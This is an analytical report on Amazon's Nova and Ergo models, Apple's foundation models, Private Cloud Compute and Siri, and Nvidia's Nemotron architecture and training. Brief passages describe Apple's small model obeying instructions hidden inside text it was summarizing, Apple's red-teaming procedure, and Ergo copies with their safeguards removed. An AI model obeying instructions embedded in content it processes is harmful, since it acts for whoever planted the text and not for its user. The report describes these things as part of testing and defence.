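Nova Premier, the most capable model of the first generation, followed in April 2025. It accepted up to a million tokens, and Amazon promoted it partly as a teacher for distilling smaller models. But it was already well behind, solving 42.4% of the software repairs in SWE-Bench Verified, compared with the 63.8% Google had reported for Gemini 2.5 Pro a month earlier. Unlike Premier, Gemini reasoned at length before answering, which Google had trained it to do through reinforcement learning.

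Amazon added that ability in the second generation, released in December 2025. The technical report, *Amazon Nova 2 Family of Models*, describes controls that let customers choose how long Nova 2 Lite or Pro reasons, balancing accuracy against speed and cost. Nova 2 Omni accepted text, images, video and audio and produced text and images, and Nova 2 Sonic handled spoken conversation. Amazon said that Nova 2 Pro equaled or beat Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 10 of 16 benchmarks. Sonnet was Anthropic's mid-priced model, so Nova was now competitive in the middle of the market but not at the top.

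### Nova Act and Nova Forge

In March 2025, Luan's lab released its first product, Nova Act, a model and developer tools for automating work in a web browser, such as filling in forms or booking appointments. The hard part is reliability over many steps. If an agent gets each step right 90% of the time, and errors are independent, it finishes a 20-step task only 0.9²⁰ ≈ 12% of the time, compared with 82% if it gets each step right 99% of the time. Nova Act therefore had developers break a task into short commands and put ordinary program code between them to check the results.

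Amazon reported that Nova Act identified text elements on web pages with 94% accuracy on the ScreenSpot benchmark, compared with 90% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 88% for OpenAI's browser agent. ScreenSpot tests whether a model can find the right thing to click, not whether it can complete a whole task.

Amazon launched Nova Forge with Nova 2 for customers who wanted to take part in training. Training a finished model heavily on a company's own documents often makes it worse at other tasks. Forge let customers start from a checkpoint, a copy of the model saved partway through training, and add their own data from there. eCommerceNews reported that the service also supported reinforcement learning in simulated environments, and that Amazon called the resulting models "Novellas." Customers ran them on Bedrock.

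Early Forge customers included Reddit, Sony, Booking.com and Nomura Research Institute. Jassy told investors in 2025 that Nova was the second most popular model family on Bedrock. That ranking suggests real use, but Bedrock did not yet offer OpenAI's main models, so Nova had less competition there than in the market as a whole. Amazon did not say how much revenue Nova brought in.

### The retreat from Nova

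Two weeks after Amazon launched Nova 2, Prasad was leaving and Jassy gave the AGI organization to Peter DeSantis, a long-serving AWS executive who had helped build its cloud infrastructure. DeSantis would also run Amazon's chip design and quantum computing. Abbeel took charge of frontier model research.

In 2026 Amazon closed the AGI Lab and laid off staff. Constantin reported at the end of July, drawing on Business Insider, that Amazon had begun to deprecate most of the Nova line, including Premier, Omni, Reel and Canvas. Existing customers kept their support, but some employees described the models as in "KTLO" ("keep the lights on") mode. Amazon moved the resources to Abbeel's group, Frontier Model Research (FMR), which was to produce one new flagship model in time for re:Invent, the annual AWS conference.

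Constantin describes this as a retreat from a race that Amazon had never led. Amazon certainly narrowed its range, since it had been trying to maintain text, image, video, speech and browser models at once, and few of them were among the best of their kind. But work on the replacement had started well before July. *Amazon is entering the AI price wars* (Fried, 2026) quotes Matt Wood, AWS's chief AI and technology officer, on a new "production line" for models that Amazon had begun to build about 11 months before December, which would have been around January, within weeks of DeSantis's appointment. By July, Amazon was probably removing products it had already decided not to continue.

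### How Ergo works

The first model from that production line was Ergo, which Amazon released on December 1, 2026. AWS already offered more than 100 open-weight models on Bedrock, but *AWS adds open-weight AI model Ergo for agentic coding and complex workloads* (Gillin, 2026) reports that Ergo was the first one Amazon had built from scratch.

Ergo is a mixture-of-experts model with 1.1 trillion parameters, 55 billion of them active for any one token. TrustList's *Ergo*, an entry in a software directory, gives the layout as 256 routed experts plus one shared expert. The router picks eight of the 256 for each token, and every token also passes through the shared one. If all the experts are the same size, these figures are enough to work out where the parameters are. Let *e* be the size of one expert, added up over all the layers, and *s* everything outside the experts, in billions:

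257*e* + *s* = 1,100

9*e* + *s* = 55

Subtracting the second line from the first gives 248*e* = 1,045. Each expert therefore has about 4.2 billion parameters, and about 17 billion lie outside the experts. The nine experts used for each token account for about 38 billion of the 55 billion active parameters.

The smallest version of Ergo takes up 626 GB. It stores most parameters in MXFP4, a format that uses 4 bits per parameter plus one scaling factor for every 32 parameters. At the usual 2 bytes per parameter, Ergo needs 2.22 TB. Amazon's Hugging Face page lists the model at 598 billion parameters, most likely because the site counts stored bytes and MXFP4 packs two parameters into each byte.

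Ergo has a context length of a million tokens and can produce up to 128,000 tokens of output, according to Millward (2026) in *AWS Launches Amazon Ergo As Partners See Open-Weight AI Opportunity*. It accepts and produces only text, which is a step back from Nova 2. This matters for software work because an engineer can't give it a screenshot of a broken page.

Less is publicly known about how Amazon trained Ergo. Herrera reports that post-training used a mix of chips that included Amazon's Trainium. This doesn't show which chips Amazon used for pre-training, which normally takes more compute, or how much of the post-training ran on Trainium. Ergo has 55 billion active parameters, so its pre-training would pass the EU's 10²⁵ FLOP threshold at about 30 trillion tokens, slightly fewer than Microsoft used for MAI-Base-1.

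The role of Amazon's own chips is much clearer in running the model. On Bedrock, Ergo generates more than 400 tokens per second on Trainium3 chips, which Amazon says is over twice the speed of models with similar capabilities. A faster version, Ergo Turbo, reaches 2,200 tokens per second. It runs on Trainium3SR, a system that divides the work between two kinds of chip. Trainium3 processes the user's input, many tokens at once, and the other chip generates the answer.

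Generating text is a different problem, because each new token depends on the ones before it. For every token, the system has to read the active parameters from memory again. At about half a byte each, 55 billion parameters come to nearly 30 GB, so generating 2,200 tokens per second for a single user would mean reading more than 60 terabytes per second, unless the system produces several tokens per pass. The second chip has large amounts of fast memory built into the processor, which shortens those reads. An agent that writes code, tests it and tries again may repeat this loop hundreds of times, so faster generation can let it attempt more in an hour.

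### Price and licence

Ergo costs $1 per million input tokens and $3 per million output tokens on Bedrock. TrustList also lists a price of $0.03 per million for cached input, which is text the server has recently processed and can reuse. The discount is important for agents because they resend much of the same material at every step. An agent that sends the same 200,000 tokens of code and notes at each of 50 steps uses 10 million input tokens, which would cost $10 at full price but about $0.30 if nearly all of them were cached.

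Low token prices don't guarantee a cheap result, since a model can use more tokens to do the same job. Amazon measured the average cost on its own software tasks, which was $1.41 for Ergo and $1.58 for Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model from China's Moonshot AI. Ergo's advantage on these tasks was mainly speed, as it took 14.3 minutes per task and Kimi took 21.7.

Customers can download the model for free, but few already own equipment that can run it. According to *Amazon Ergo* (Cornelißen, 2026), even the 626 GB version needs at least four of Nvidia's GB300 chips or eight B200s. If European companies use Bedrock instead, AWS may process their requests outside the EU, because Ergo is available only through global routing in AWS regions such as Frankfurt.

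Amazon wrote its own licence for Ergo, which is more permissive than many but does not count as open source. As Cornelißen explains, users may modify the model, sell it or build it into commercial products without crediting Amazon, as long as they pass the licence on with every copy. The main restriction is that a company that lets others send requests to Ergo over the internet needs a separate agreement with Amazon if its revenue over 12 months, including its affiliates and all its other business, is more than $20 million. A software firm that uses Ergo for a support chat inside its own product does not need one.

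The licence also bans trying to reconstruct the training data and deliberately removing the model's safeguards, although modified versions without them were on Hugging Face within a day. Amazon states that it did not design or test Ergo for uses that the EU's AI Act classes as high-risk, such as screening job applicants. The licence has no rule about training other models on Ergo's output, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic restrict such use of their own models' output.

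### Three results that disagree

DeSantis conceded in his re:Invent keynote that the newest closed models were still slightly better than Ergo but called the comparison "close," Gillin reported. In Amazon's own figures, Ergo is ahead of those models on one test and far behind on others. All scores below are percentages except those for AutomationBench-AA, which has its own scale.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Who ran it | Ergo | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Opus 5.5 | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.5 |
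| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSWE | Public software engineering tasks | Amazon | 74.2 | 77.9 | 71.3 | 71.2 | 69.2 |
| AI SWE | Private software tasks from Amazon's businesses | Amazon | 65.4 | 58.6 | 85.3 | 80.8 | 55.3 |
| Ultra Long Horizon | Very long private tasks | Amazon | 20.5 | 13.1 | 60.1 | 44.9 | 7.3 |
| Terminal-Bench Science 0.1 | Scientific work in a command line | Amazon | 21.3 | 35.7 | 61.2 | 67.9 | 6.3 |
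| AutomationBench-AA | Professional tasks | Outside leaderboard | 70.0 | 73.3 | 69.5 | 68.5 | 47.3 |

DeepSWE, AI SWE and Terminal-Bench Science all score a model by the share of tasks it completes on its first attempt. Ergo's best headline result is on DeepSWE, where it leads Anthropic's Opus 5.5 by about three points. But DeepSWE barely separates old models from new ones. GPT-6 Astra beat its predecessor, GPT-5.5, by only two points on DeepSWE, compared with 25 on AI SWE and more than 60 on Terminal-Bench Science. Developers may have trained their models on many tasks like the ones in DeepSWE, or faulty tasks may keep even excellent models from scoring much higher. In either case, a three-point lead is poor evidence that Ergo is better at programming than Opus 5.5.

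AI SWE is harder to train for because Amazon drew the tasks from its own businesses, from retail to chip design, and kept the data out of training. Ergo beat every other open-weight model on it, including Kimi, which had done better than Ergo on DeepSWE. That could mean Kimi's developers had tuned it more closely to public tests. Ergo could also have had an advantage even if no test data leaked, because its developers may have trained it on other Amazon code with similar tools and conventions, or picked the version that did best on these tasks.

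Ergo finished 20 points behind Opus 5.5 on Amazon's own work, and the comparison would be even worse for Ergo if that test favored it. The gap is larger on Ultra Long Horizon, another of the private tests. Amazon promotes Ergo for carrying out long tasks alone, but Opus completed almost three times as many of the very long tasks.

Terminal-Bench Science shows how uneven Ergo's abilities are. Ergo completed about a fifth of the tasks, while Astra completed more than two-thirds. The leading models have improved quickly, since GPT-5.5 completed only 6.3% and Anthropic's previous Opus 9.0%. Ergo came between the two generations, as it did on AI SWE, and that is probably its general level in software and technical work. DeSantis's added claim that Ergo is ahead of the best models of a few months earlier is better supported than the word "close."

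Amazon ran both private tests and most of the public ones itself. On AutomationBench-AA, which outsiders ran, Ergo scored just above Opus 5.5 and Astra. It did less well on broader outside measures. Cornelißen reports that Ergo scored 38 on the index compiled by Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, compared with 47 for Kimi K3.1 Pro. EconoTimes' *Amazon’s Ergo Tops U.S. Open-Weight Agent Rankings at 1,108* (2026) reports that Ergo ranked fourth among open models and 32nd overall on agent tasks. It was first among American open models, but only four points above Inkling 2 Small, from the startup Thinking Machines Lab.

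Amazon's claim that Ergo is the best American open-weight model holds on the seven coding benchmarks it reported, three of which are its own private tests. The claim does not hold on GDPval-AA, a test of tasks from many occupations that Amazon also ran, where five open-weight models beat Ergo, two of them American. Cornelißen points out that Amazon did not compare Ergo with DeepSeek.

### A return to model development, or a way to sell cloud services

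Ergo can be read as Amazon's return to model development after an unsuccessful first attempt. Titan and Nova spread the company's effort over many products, while Ergo came from a single team that worked on one model for less than a year. Nova Premier trailed its competitors badly on software repairs, but Ergo beats the previous generation of closed models on most of Amazon's coding tests. Wood told Fried that Amazon has "high ambition for Ergo itself and future models," and a production line would make little sense if the company planned only one release.

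The other reading is that Ergo mainly helps Amazon sell computing. Fried notes that Amazon can give the model away and still earn money from running it, which OpenAI and Anthropic cannot do to the same extent. Slashdot's *Amazon Releases Its First Open-Weight Model 'Ergo'* (2026) quotes TechCrunch as saying that Amazon had optimized Ergo for its own chips, and that it was unclear how easily others could run it at first. Forrester analyst Mike Gualtieri told Herrera that Ergo keeps Amazon "in the model game, but it doesn't leapfrog anyone." Jason Anderson of Moor Insights & Strategy thought Amazon had decided to compete on cost and efficiency.

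The licence fits this second reading closely. Microsoft and Google are far above the $20 million limit, so they need Amazon's agreement to sell access to Ergo as Amazon does. Their customers may still run the model on machines rented from them. But anyone who wants Ergo as a ready-made service from a large cloud provider has to use AWS or a company that has a deal with Amazon.

Ergo also fills a gap in what AWS sells. Many of the best open-weight models are Chinese. According to *AWS unveils open-weight AI model Ergo* (Mzekandaba, 2026), DeSantis said in his keynote that this worried customers because of security, new regulations and continuity of supply. Demand for open-weight models is growing fast. On one service from the data company Databricks, their share of token traffic rose from 7.3% in July to 30.9% in November, according to Millward. If that business stays on AWS because Ergo is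 available, Amazon gains even when a customer later chooses a different model.

The two readings are compatible, and DeSantis's job combines them, since he runs both the models and the chips. For now, the second explains more of Amazon's choices. The open weights, the low price, the hosting limit and the speed on Trainium all bring customers to AWS, and Amazon plans to offer the same fast hardware for other companies' models. Amazon's capital spending is forecast at about $220 billion for 2026, so it could justify the cost of a model that made its data centers only slightly more attractive.

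A company with that aim needs a good American open-weight model and can leave the frontier to the labs it invests in and hosts. It has much less reason to spend the money needed to match Opus 5.5 on Amazon's own software tasks. If FMR's next model closes most of that 20-point gap, the case that Amazon itself wants to be a frontier developer will be much stronger.

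## Apple's foundation models, private cloud and delayed Siri

Apple does not rent out cloud computing or sell its models separately. It trains them for Apple Intelligence features on iPhones, iPads and Macs, such as rewriting an email or summarizing notifications. A small, fast model that keeps data private is therefore more useful to Apple than to Amazon or Microsoft, but Apple still needs larger models for harder requests.

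### A small model on the device, larger ones on servers

*Apple Intelligence Foundation Language Models* (Gunter, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes Apple's first pair of models. One has about 3 billion parameters and runs on the device. The other is larger and runs on servers, but Apple did not publish its size. The phone can summarize a message without an internet connection and at almost no cost to Apple, and it sends harder requests to the server.

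Apple specializes the small model with adapters, which are small sets of extra parameters trained for one task while the main model stays unchanged. An adapter typically takes up tens of megabytes, so the phone can load one for summaries, then swap it for another. While building the summary adapter, Apple found that the small model tended to follow instructions in the text it was supposed to summarize. The server model did not, so Apple trained the adapter on the server model's summaries of such texts.

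*Apple Intelligence Foundation Language Models* (2025), a second report with the same title, describes a change in how Apple trained the small model. Apple trained it on about 14 trillion tokens, expanded it into a mixture-of-experts model with 64 experts, and trained that version on another trillion. It then used the expanded model as the teacher while repeating the last tenth of the small model's training. This cut the cost of training a teacher by 90%. Apple trained the small model on more than 4,600 tokens per parameter, over six times as many as Microsoft used for phi-4. Training a small model this heavily makes sense when it will run on a great many phones.

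Apple designed its 2025 server model so that chips spend less time waiting for one another. Chips that split each layer of a model between them normally exchange results twice per layer, or 2L times for L layers. Apple divided the model into parallel tracks that exchange results only once every D layers, or L/D times, which is one-eighth as many exchanges when D = 4. Apple trained the model on 8,192 of Google's TPU chips. It had also used TPUs in 2024, so it relied on Google's hardware well before it used Google's models.

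### Fitting 3 billion parameters on a phone

At 16 bits per parameter, the small model needs

3 × 10⁹ × 16 bits ÷ 8 bits per byte = 6 GB,

which is most of the 8 GB of memory in an iPhone 15 Pro, one of the first phones to support Apple Intelligence. At 2 bits per parameter, it needs only 0.75 GB. The 2024 model averaged 3.7 bits, or about 1.4 GB, and the 2025 model reached 2 bits for most of its parameters.

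Two bits can distinguish only four values. Rounding a finished model that coarsely would do a lot of damage, so Apple used quantization-aware training, in which the model trains with rounded parameters and can adapt to them. For a parameter *w*, the rounded value is

s × (clamp(round(w/s + z)) − z).

Here *s* sets the spacing between the allowed values, *z* shifts them, and "clamp" replaces anything outside the range with the nearest limit. For example, if s = 0.1, z = 0.5 and the whole numbers from −1 to 2 are allowed, the four possible values are −0.15, −0.05, 0.05 and 0.15. A parameter of 0.08 becomes 0.05, and one of 0.4, which is out of range, becomes 0.15. Wider spacing would represent 0.4 more accurately but lose more of the differences among small parameters, so Apple's training method also adjusts the spacing.

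The model makes each prediction with the rounded parameters, and the algorithm corrects a high-precision copy of them. A tiny change to a parameter usually leaves its rounded value the same, so the algorithm would normally make no correction. Apple avoids this by ignoring the rounding when it calculates corrections. Small corrections accumulate until a parameter rounds to the next allowed value, and other parameters adjust to compensate for the remaining errors.

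After training, Apple adds an adapter that recovers some of the lost quality. Apple's 2025 report gives these scores before and after compression, where IFEval is a test of following precise instructions:

| Model | Bits per parameter | MMLU (%) | IFEval (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| On-device, original | 16 | 67.8 | 85.1 |
| On-device, compressed | 2 | 64.4 | 82.3 |
| Server, original | 16 | 80.0 | 89.1 |
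| Server, compressed | 3.6 | 79.2 | 90.2 |

Compression shrank the on-device model to roughly an eighth of its size and lowered its score on each test by about three points. Apple compressed the server model only after training, using a format designed for computer graphics textures. The format packs 36 parameters into 128 bits, and Apple's graphics processors already have circuits to unpack it.

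Apple relies more on human comparisons than on benchmarks to evaluate its models. In 2024 its raters preferred the on-device model on 47.7% of requests and Microsoft's Phi-3-mini on 28.1%. They also preferred the server model to GPT-3.5 more than half the time. But Apple (2024) did not include GPT-4 in its list of models that the server model compared favorably with.

In 2025 Apple reported that its on-device model outperformed Qwen-2.5-3B and was competitive with somewhat larger models from Alibaba and Google. The server model beat Meta's Llama 4 Scout but lost to GPT-4o, which OpenAI had released 14 months earlier. Most of the on-device comparisons used the uncompressed model, so phones ran a slightly weaker model than the one raters judged.

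### How a request travels through Private Cloud Compute

In 2024, Apple announced *Private Cloud Compute* (PCC), a system for processing requests on servers that was designed to make personal data inaccessible to everyone but the user, including Apple. Users normally have to trust the company that runs the server.

Suppose someone asks Siri to compare two long contracts in her email. The phone finds the contracts itself, because Siri's index of her content and its catalog of app actions work entirely on the device, according to 01net's *Apple introduces Siri AI, a profoundly more capable and personal assistant*. If the comparison is too hard for the phone's own model, the phone sends the request and the relevant text off the device, but not the rest of her mailbox.

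The phone checks the server before sending anything. A security chip in the server computes and signs a fingerprint of the server's software, which changes if anyone alters that software. The phone accepts the server only if the fingerprint matches a release that Apple has approved and entered in a public log. It then encrypts the request so that only servers that have passed this check can read it. A relay run by another company hides the phone's internet address from Apple, and a one-time credential shows that the request is legitimate without identifying the user. Hiding the user's identity makes it hard for an attacker who has compromised one server to steer a particular person's requests to it.

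The server decrypts the request, runs the model, sends back an encrypted answer and deletes the data. It also creates a new encryption key for its storage at every restart and never saves the old one, so any data left behind by accident would be unreadable.

Engineers usually diagnose a faulty server by logging in to it, which may expose customers' data. Willison (2024) pointed out that Apple designed PCC to keep that data even from its own engineers fixing an outage. The servers have no remote login and can send out only the types of logs and measurements that Apple specified in advance. Adding a login tool would change the software's fingerprint, and phones would reject the server unless Apple published the altered software.

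Outside researchers can inspect that software. Apple publishes the executable code that runs on its servers, provides tools for running it on a Mac, and pays rewards for finding serious flaws. In June 2026 it extended PCC to Nvidia chips in Google's data centers. In *Expanding Private Cloud Compute*, Apple promised researchers the same access there, including to live servers in a research mode. Apple still controls the software and keeps a tamper-evident ledger of the Google hardware. For the most sensitive components, it requires proof from at least two independent suppliers. These protections were to be phased in over the summer preview, so early users did not have all of them.

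### What privacy does not protect against

Private Cloud Compute makes it much harder for Apple, Google or an intruder to secretly read users' requests. The published software could still contain a flaw that no one has noticed, and the system can't protect data on a phone that an attacker already controls. It also doesn't cover requests that users choose to send to ChatGPT through Siri, because those go to OpenAI.

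Apple's privacy protections do not prevent its models from making factual errors. In December 2024, Apple Intelligence summarized a BBC news alert with the false claim that Luigi Mangione, the man accused of killing the head of the insurer UnitedHealthcare, had shot himself. The BBC complained, and Apple suspended summaries for news apps the next month.

Privacy also makes some safety work harder. A lab that keeps records of conversations can look for people who repeatedly try to misuse its models. Apple has deliberately given up that ability, so it depends more on testing before release and on filters that check each request and answer.

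### The Siri that Apple promised in 2024

In June 2024 Apple announced a more personal Siri that would draw on a user's messages, mail and files, understand what was on the screen, and take actions within and across apps. It advertised these abilities with the iPhone 16 that autumn. In March 2025 it postponed them and withdrew an advertisement.

Press reports attributed the delay to poor reliability. Robby Walker, who ran the Siri team, reportedly told staff that the features worked properly only two-thirds to 80% of the time in testing. That is too unreliable for an assistant that sends messages and changes calendar entries. Craig Federighi, Apple's head of software, later said that Apple had built a working first version but could not make it reliable enough, and had moved to a second design.

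Apple moved Siri from its AI chief, John Giannandrea, to Mike Rockwell, who had led development of the Vision Pro headset and now reported to Federighi. Ruoming Pang, the head of the foundation models team, left for Meta that summer. In December 2025 Apple announced that Giannandrea would retire in 2026 (also noted in IBTimes UK's *Apple Taps Google Gemini to Power Siri AI*) and hired Amar Subramanya, a former Google engineer, to lead work on its models. Thurrott's *Apple Reveals New Siri AI and Other Software Updates* (2026) reported that John Ternus would succeed Tim Cook as chief executive on September 1, 2026. There is no good evidence that Siri was the reason.

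### The agreement with Google

On January 12, 2026, Apple and Google announced a multi-year agreement under which Apple's next models would be "based on Google's Gemini models and cloud technology" (joint statement published by Google, 2026). Apple had considered OpenAI and Anthropic before it chose Google, according to Engadget's *Apple's Siri AI will be powered by Gemini* (2026). The companies did not disclose the price, but Bloomberg had earlier reported that Apple planned to pay about $1 billion a year (*Apple, Google Confirm Multiyear Deal for AI Technology, Siri*, 2026).

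AppleInsider objected to reports that Apple was giving up its own Siri for Gemini, since Google's technology would sit underneath Apple's models, and reported that Google would get no Apple user data. In June 2026 Apple introduced five models that it had "custom-built in collaboration with Google":

| Model | Where it runs | Parameters | Main uses |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AFM 3 Core | Device | 3 billion | General on-device features |
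| AFM 3 Core Advanced | Most capable devices | 20 billion, 1 to 4 billion active | Expressive voices, dictation |
| AFM 3 Cloud | Apple's servers | Not disclosed | Most server requests |
| ADM 3 Cloud | Apple's servers | Not disclosed | Creating and editing images |
| AFM 3 Cloud Pro | Nvidia chips in Google Cloud | Not disclosed | Complex reasoning and using tools |

All five models started from a common foundation, but Apple did not specify whether that was a Gemini model, a model distilled from Gemini, or one that Apple had trained with Google's methods. That makes it harder to judge how much Apple could do without Google.

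Apple still contributes research of its own, as in AFM 3 Core Advanced. Even at 2 bits each, its 20 billion parameters would take up 5 GB, so the phone keeps the full model in flash storage and loads only part of it into memory. Flash storage is too slow to load new experts for every token, so the model selects a set of experts for the whole prompt and updates it only occasionally as it generates its response.

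Raters preferred AFM 3 Cloud to the 2025 server model on 64.7% of text requests and the older model on 8.7%. The improvement on the phone was smaller, where raters preferred AFM 3 Core to its predecessor by 45.6% to 23.3%. Apple compared the new models only with its own earlier ones, so the results show that the new generation is much better but not how close it is to GPT or Claude.

### What had shipped by December 2026

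Apple released its new assistant, Siri AI, as an English-only beta with its software updates on September 14, 2026, 27 months after first promising it. On October 26 Apple added Japanese, French, Korean, Spanish and Portuguese, still in beta, according to EconoTimes' *Apple Adds Five Languages to Siri AI Beta Through 27.2 Updates* (2026).

AppleInsider's *Siri AI expands to five more languages* (2026) reported that Siri AI could find personal information and carry out multi-step tasks, both central to what Apple promised in 2024. Users in the European Union were still excluded. Apple's *macOS 27* page attributes Siri AI's absence from iPhones and iPads there to the EU's Digital Markets Act, which requires large platforms to open some features to competitors. Newswav's *iOS 27* reported that Apple also announced the product without a release in China.

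Early reviewers disagreed about how impressive the new Siri was. Christoffel (2026) was enthusiastic after a month with the test version in *iOS 27’s new Siri delivers in every single way I’d hoped for*, while Smith (2026) found it practical but plain in *iOS 27 preview*. Neither review shows whether Apple has fixed the reliability problem of 2025. In June Apple published ratings for Siri's voices and for dictation, but no success rate for multi-step tasks.

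### Falling behind, or renting sensibly

Kahn and Nolan's *Google wins big in AI deal with Apple* (2026) treated the agreement as a sign of Apple's struggles with AI. John Gruber of Daring Fireball (2026) joked about the announcement's wording, concluding that Apple Foundation Models "didn't actually have a foundation." Apple's own results support the criticism. Its 2025 server model trailed a competitor's model from the previous year, and Apple turned to outside suppliers for Siri only after advertising features it could not deliver.

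One argument for renting is its low cost. If the reported $1 billion a year is right, Apple is paying less than half a percent of Amazon's planned capital spending for 2026, and far less than the $20 billion that, according to court documents, Google paid Apple in 2022 to be Safari's default search engine. Apple earns most of its money from devices, and its customers need Siri to work, even if Apple did not train the best model itself. PCC also lets Apple use Google's technology without sharing customers' data with Google.

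Renting Google's model was a good decision mainly because Apple had fallen behind. Training a competitive model on its own would have cost Apple far more and delayed Siri again, with no guarantee of success. But Google also makes Android and a competing assistant, and Apple can't replace Google as easily as Microsoft can switch models in Copilot. Apple's phone and server models all build on the shared foundation, so changing suppliers would mean repeating much of the training, compression and testing. Google will therefore have a strong position when the agreement comes up for renewal.

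### Apple's responsible AI policy

Apple's four responsible AI principles are to give users useful tools, represent users fairly, design with care, and protect privacy. They have changed little since Apple published them in 2024. Apple also has a more practical safety taxonomy, which it uses to classify sensitive content in training and testing. The taxonomy had 12 categories and 51 subcategories in 2024, and 6 categories and 58 subcategories a year later.

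Apple does not block everything in the taxonomy. Gunter and colleagues write that a tool for working on a user's own text may allow more than a feature that generates content the user didn't ask for, although Apple always blocks illegal content. Reviewers write policies for individual features, and separate filter models check inputs and outputs. In red teaming, a tester receives a category of harm and a method of attack, then has a fixed number of turns to get a harmful answer. The findings can influence whether a feature is ready to ship, but Gunter and colleagues do not identify an office that can stop a launch.

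Apple also tested the 2024 models with more than a thousand hostile or sensitive prompts. Raters found violations of Apple's own policy in 7.5% of the on-device model's answers and 6.3% of the server model's, while rates for competing models ranged from 13.6% to 51.3%. Apple's models had an advantage because they had been trained to follow that policy. Apple acknowledged that the benchmark was limited.

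These documents cover offensive content, bias, privacy and factual errors. Neither the technical reports nor Apple's June 2026 account of its models specifies dangerous capability levels, so they are not a frontier safety framework. Apple joined the White House's voluntary AI commitments in July 2024, which include testing for biological and cybersecurity risks. It did not sign the Seoul AI summit commitments two months earlier, under which Microsoft and Amazon agreed to publish safety frameworks.

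The omission mattered little when Apple's best model was weaker than GPT-4o and mostly rewrote text, but it matters more for AFM 3 Cloud Pro, which reasons through complex problems and uses tools. Google tests Gemini under its own framework, but Apple's additional training can change what a model will do. Apple has not said which company is responsible for testing the finished model for dangerous capabilities.

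## Nvidia and IBM: open models that support another business

Nvidia and IBM both give language models away because a free model raises demand for their other products. A company that downloads a model still needs chips to run it, and Nvidia sells most of those. The company may also need help connecting the model to old databases and proving to a regulator that someone is supervising it, and IBM sells software and consulting for that.

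An open model that supports another business only has to be good enough that customers will build on it instead of paying a closed lab for every request. Nvidia and IBM can still lose the related sales, because anyone can run Nvidia's models on a rival's chips or hire another consultant to install IBM's. Nvidia reduces this risk by tuning its models to its own hardware, and IBM by offering legal protection only on its paid service.

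### Nemotron and its two kinds of memory

Nvidia worked with Microsoft on Megatron-Turing NLG in 2021 and has released models under the name Nemotron since 2023. The third generation began with Nano in December 2025, and the largest model so far, Ultra, followed in June 2026.

| Model | Date | Total parameters | Active parameters |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nemotron 3 Nano | December 2025 | 31.6 billion | 3.2 billion |
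| Nemotron 3 Ultra | June 2026 | 550 billion | 55 billion |
| Nemotron 3.5 Lightning | August 2026 | 30 billion | 3 billion |
| Nemotron 3.5 Super | October 2026 | 120 billion | 12 billion |

On December 1, Nvidia added Nemotron 3.5 Decision, a model that makes quick choices for AI agents, and promised the first Nemotron 4 model for early 2027.

All the models in the table use a mixture of experts. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) describes layers with 128 experts, from which a router picks six for each token, and two shared experts that process every token. Ultra has 512 experts per layer, and its router picks 22 for each token. Ultra also shrinks the 8,192 numbers that represent a token to 2,048 before the experts process them, so each expert does less arithmetic and Nvidia can use more experts.

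The more unusual part of the design is how the models keep track of earlier text. Most language models use attention. For each token, an attention layer stores a key, which helps later tokens find it, and a value, which holds the information they retrieve. Every new token is compared with all the stored keys. In Ultra, each attention layer stores two keys and two values per token, each 128 numbers long, or

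2 × 2 × 128 = 512 numbers per token.

The store grows with every token, which is a problem for an agent that reads a large codebase and then works for hours.

A Mamba layer keeps a summary of fixed size, called the state, and updates it as each token arrives. In simplified form,

hₜ = aₜhₜ₋₁ + Bₜxₜ and yₜ = Cₜhₜ.

Here xₜ is the new token's input, hₜ is the state and yₜ is the layer's output. The number aₜ, between 0 and 1, sets how much of the old state the layer keeps. If aₜ stays at 0.99, about 37% of the information from a token remains after 100 more tokens, but at 0.5 almost nothing remains after ten. The layer computes a, B and C from each token, so it can learn to retain a name and forget filler words.

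A Mamba layer in Nano has a state of 64 × 64 × 128 = 524,288 numbers, however long the text is. An attention layer like Ultra's stores that many after 1,024 tokens and nearly a thousand times as many after a million tokens.

A fixed summary loses detail. Soule and Bergmann, in *IBM Granite 4.0*, write that attention still has advantages when a model has to learn from examples in its prompt. IBM therefore used one attention layer for every nine Mamba layers in Granite 4.0. *NVIDIA Nemotron 3* (2025) describes a similar compromise, mostly Mamba layers with a few attention layers that can look up any earlier token exactly.

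### How Nvidia trained Ultra, and what it released

Nvidia pre-trained Ultra on 20 trillion tokens, as it reports in *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026). The usual estimate gives

6 × (5.5 × 10¹⁰) × (2 × 10¹³) = 6.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP,

slightly less than for Microsoft's MAI-Base-1. Nvidia did much of this arithmetic in NVFP4, its own 4-bit number format. To find out what the low precision cost, it copied the model at three points in the run and continued training each copy with 16-bit numbers. The difference in training loss averaged less than 0.4%. That is a useful research result and also good advertising for chips that process 4-bit numbers quickly.

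For post-training, Nvidia built more than ten specialist teachers, for subjects such as software repair, web search and office work. It then combined their skills in one student. Microsoft did something similar by training MAI-Thinking-1 on examples that its specialists had written. Nvidia had the student write the answers, and the relevant teacher judged each token:

signal = log(teacher's probability) − log(student's probability).

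If the teacher assigns a token a probability of 0.6 and the student assigns it 0.3, the signal is log 2, or about +0.69, and training makes the student more likely to choose that token. Because each token gets its own signal, the student learns much more from each attempt than it would from ordinary reinforcement learning, which may give a long answer a single reward at the end.

The teacher model evaluated the student model's work poorly when the two had been trained on very different examples, because the student's reasoning was unlike what the teacher had been trained on. Nvidia fixed this by first training the student briefly on some of the teacher's material.

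Nvidia released the weights, recipes, training environments and much of the data. Ultra's licence is OpenMDW-1.1, a permissive licence from the Linux Foundation (Nvidia, 2026). Some of the science problems came from a proprietary dataset, so outsiders probably can't repeat the whole process exactly. Models from DeepSeek, a Chinese company, generated many of the data's worked solutions in mathematics, science and programming, which complicates Nvidia's claim to be advancing American leadership in AI.

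The largest free data release came with Nemotron 3.5. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) describes how Nvidia translated English documents into 22 Indian languages, producing 2.83 trillion tokens. Nvidia allotted only 10 billion tokens of its own training run to Indian-language text, and scores on five Indian-language tests still rose by 5 to 10 points. It is releasing the rest for other developers. At the speed Nvidia measured, translating into the twelve main languages alone would take about 455,000 chip-hours, or 1,000 chips for 19 days. Few developers would spend that much on data they didn't need, but Nvidia sells chips, which every team that trains on the data will need.

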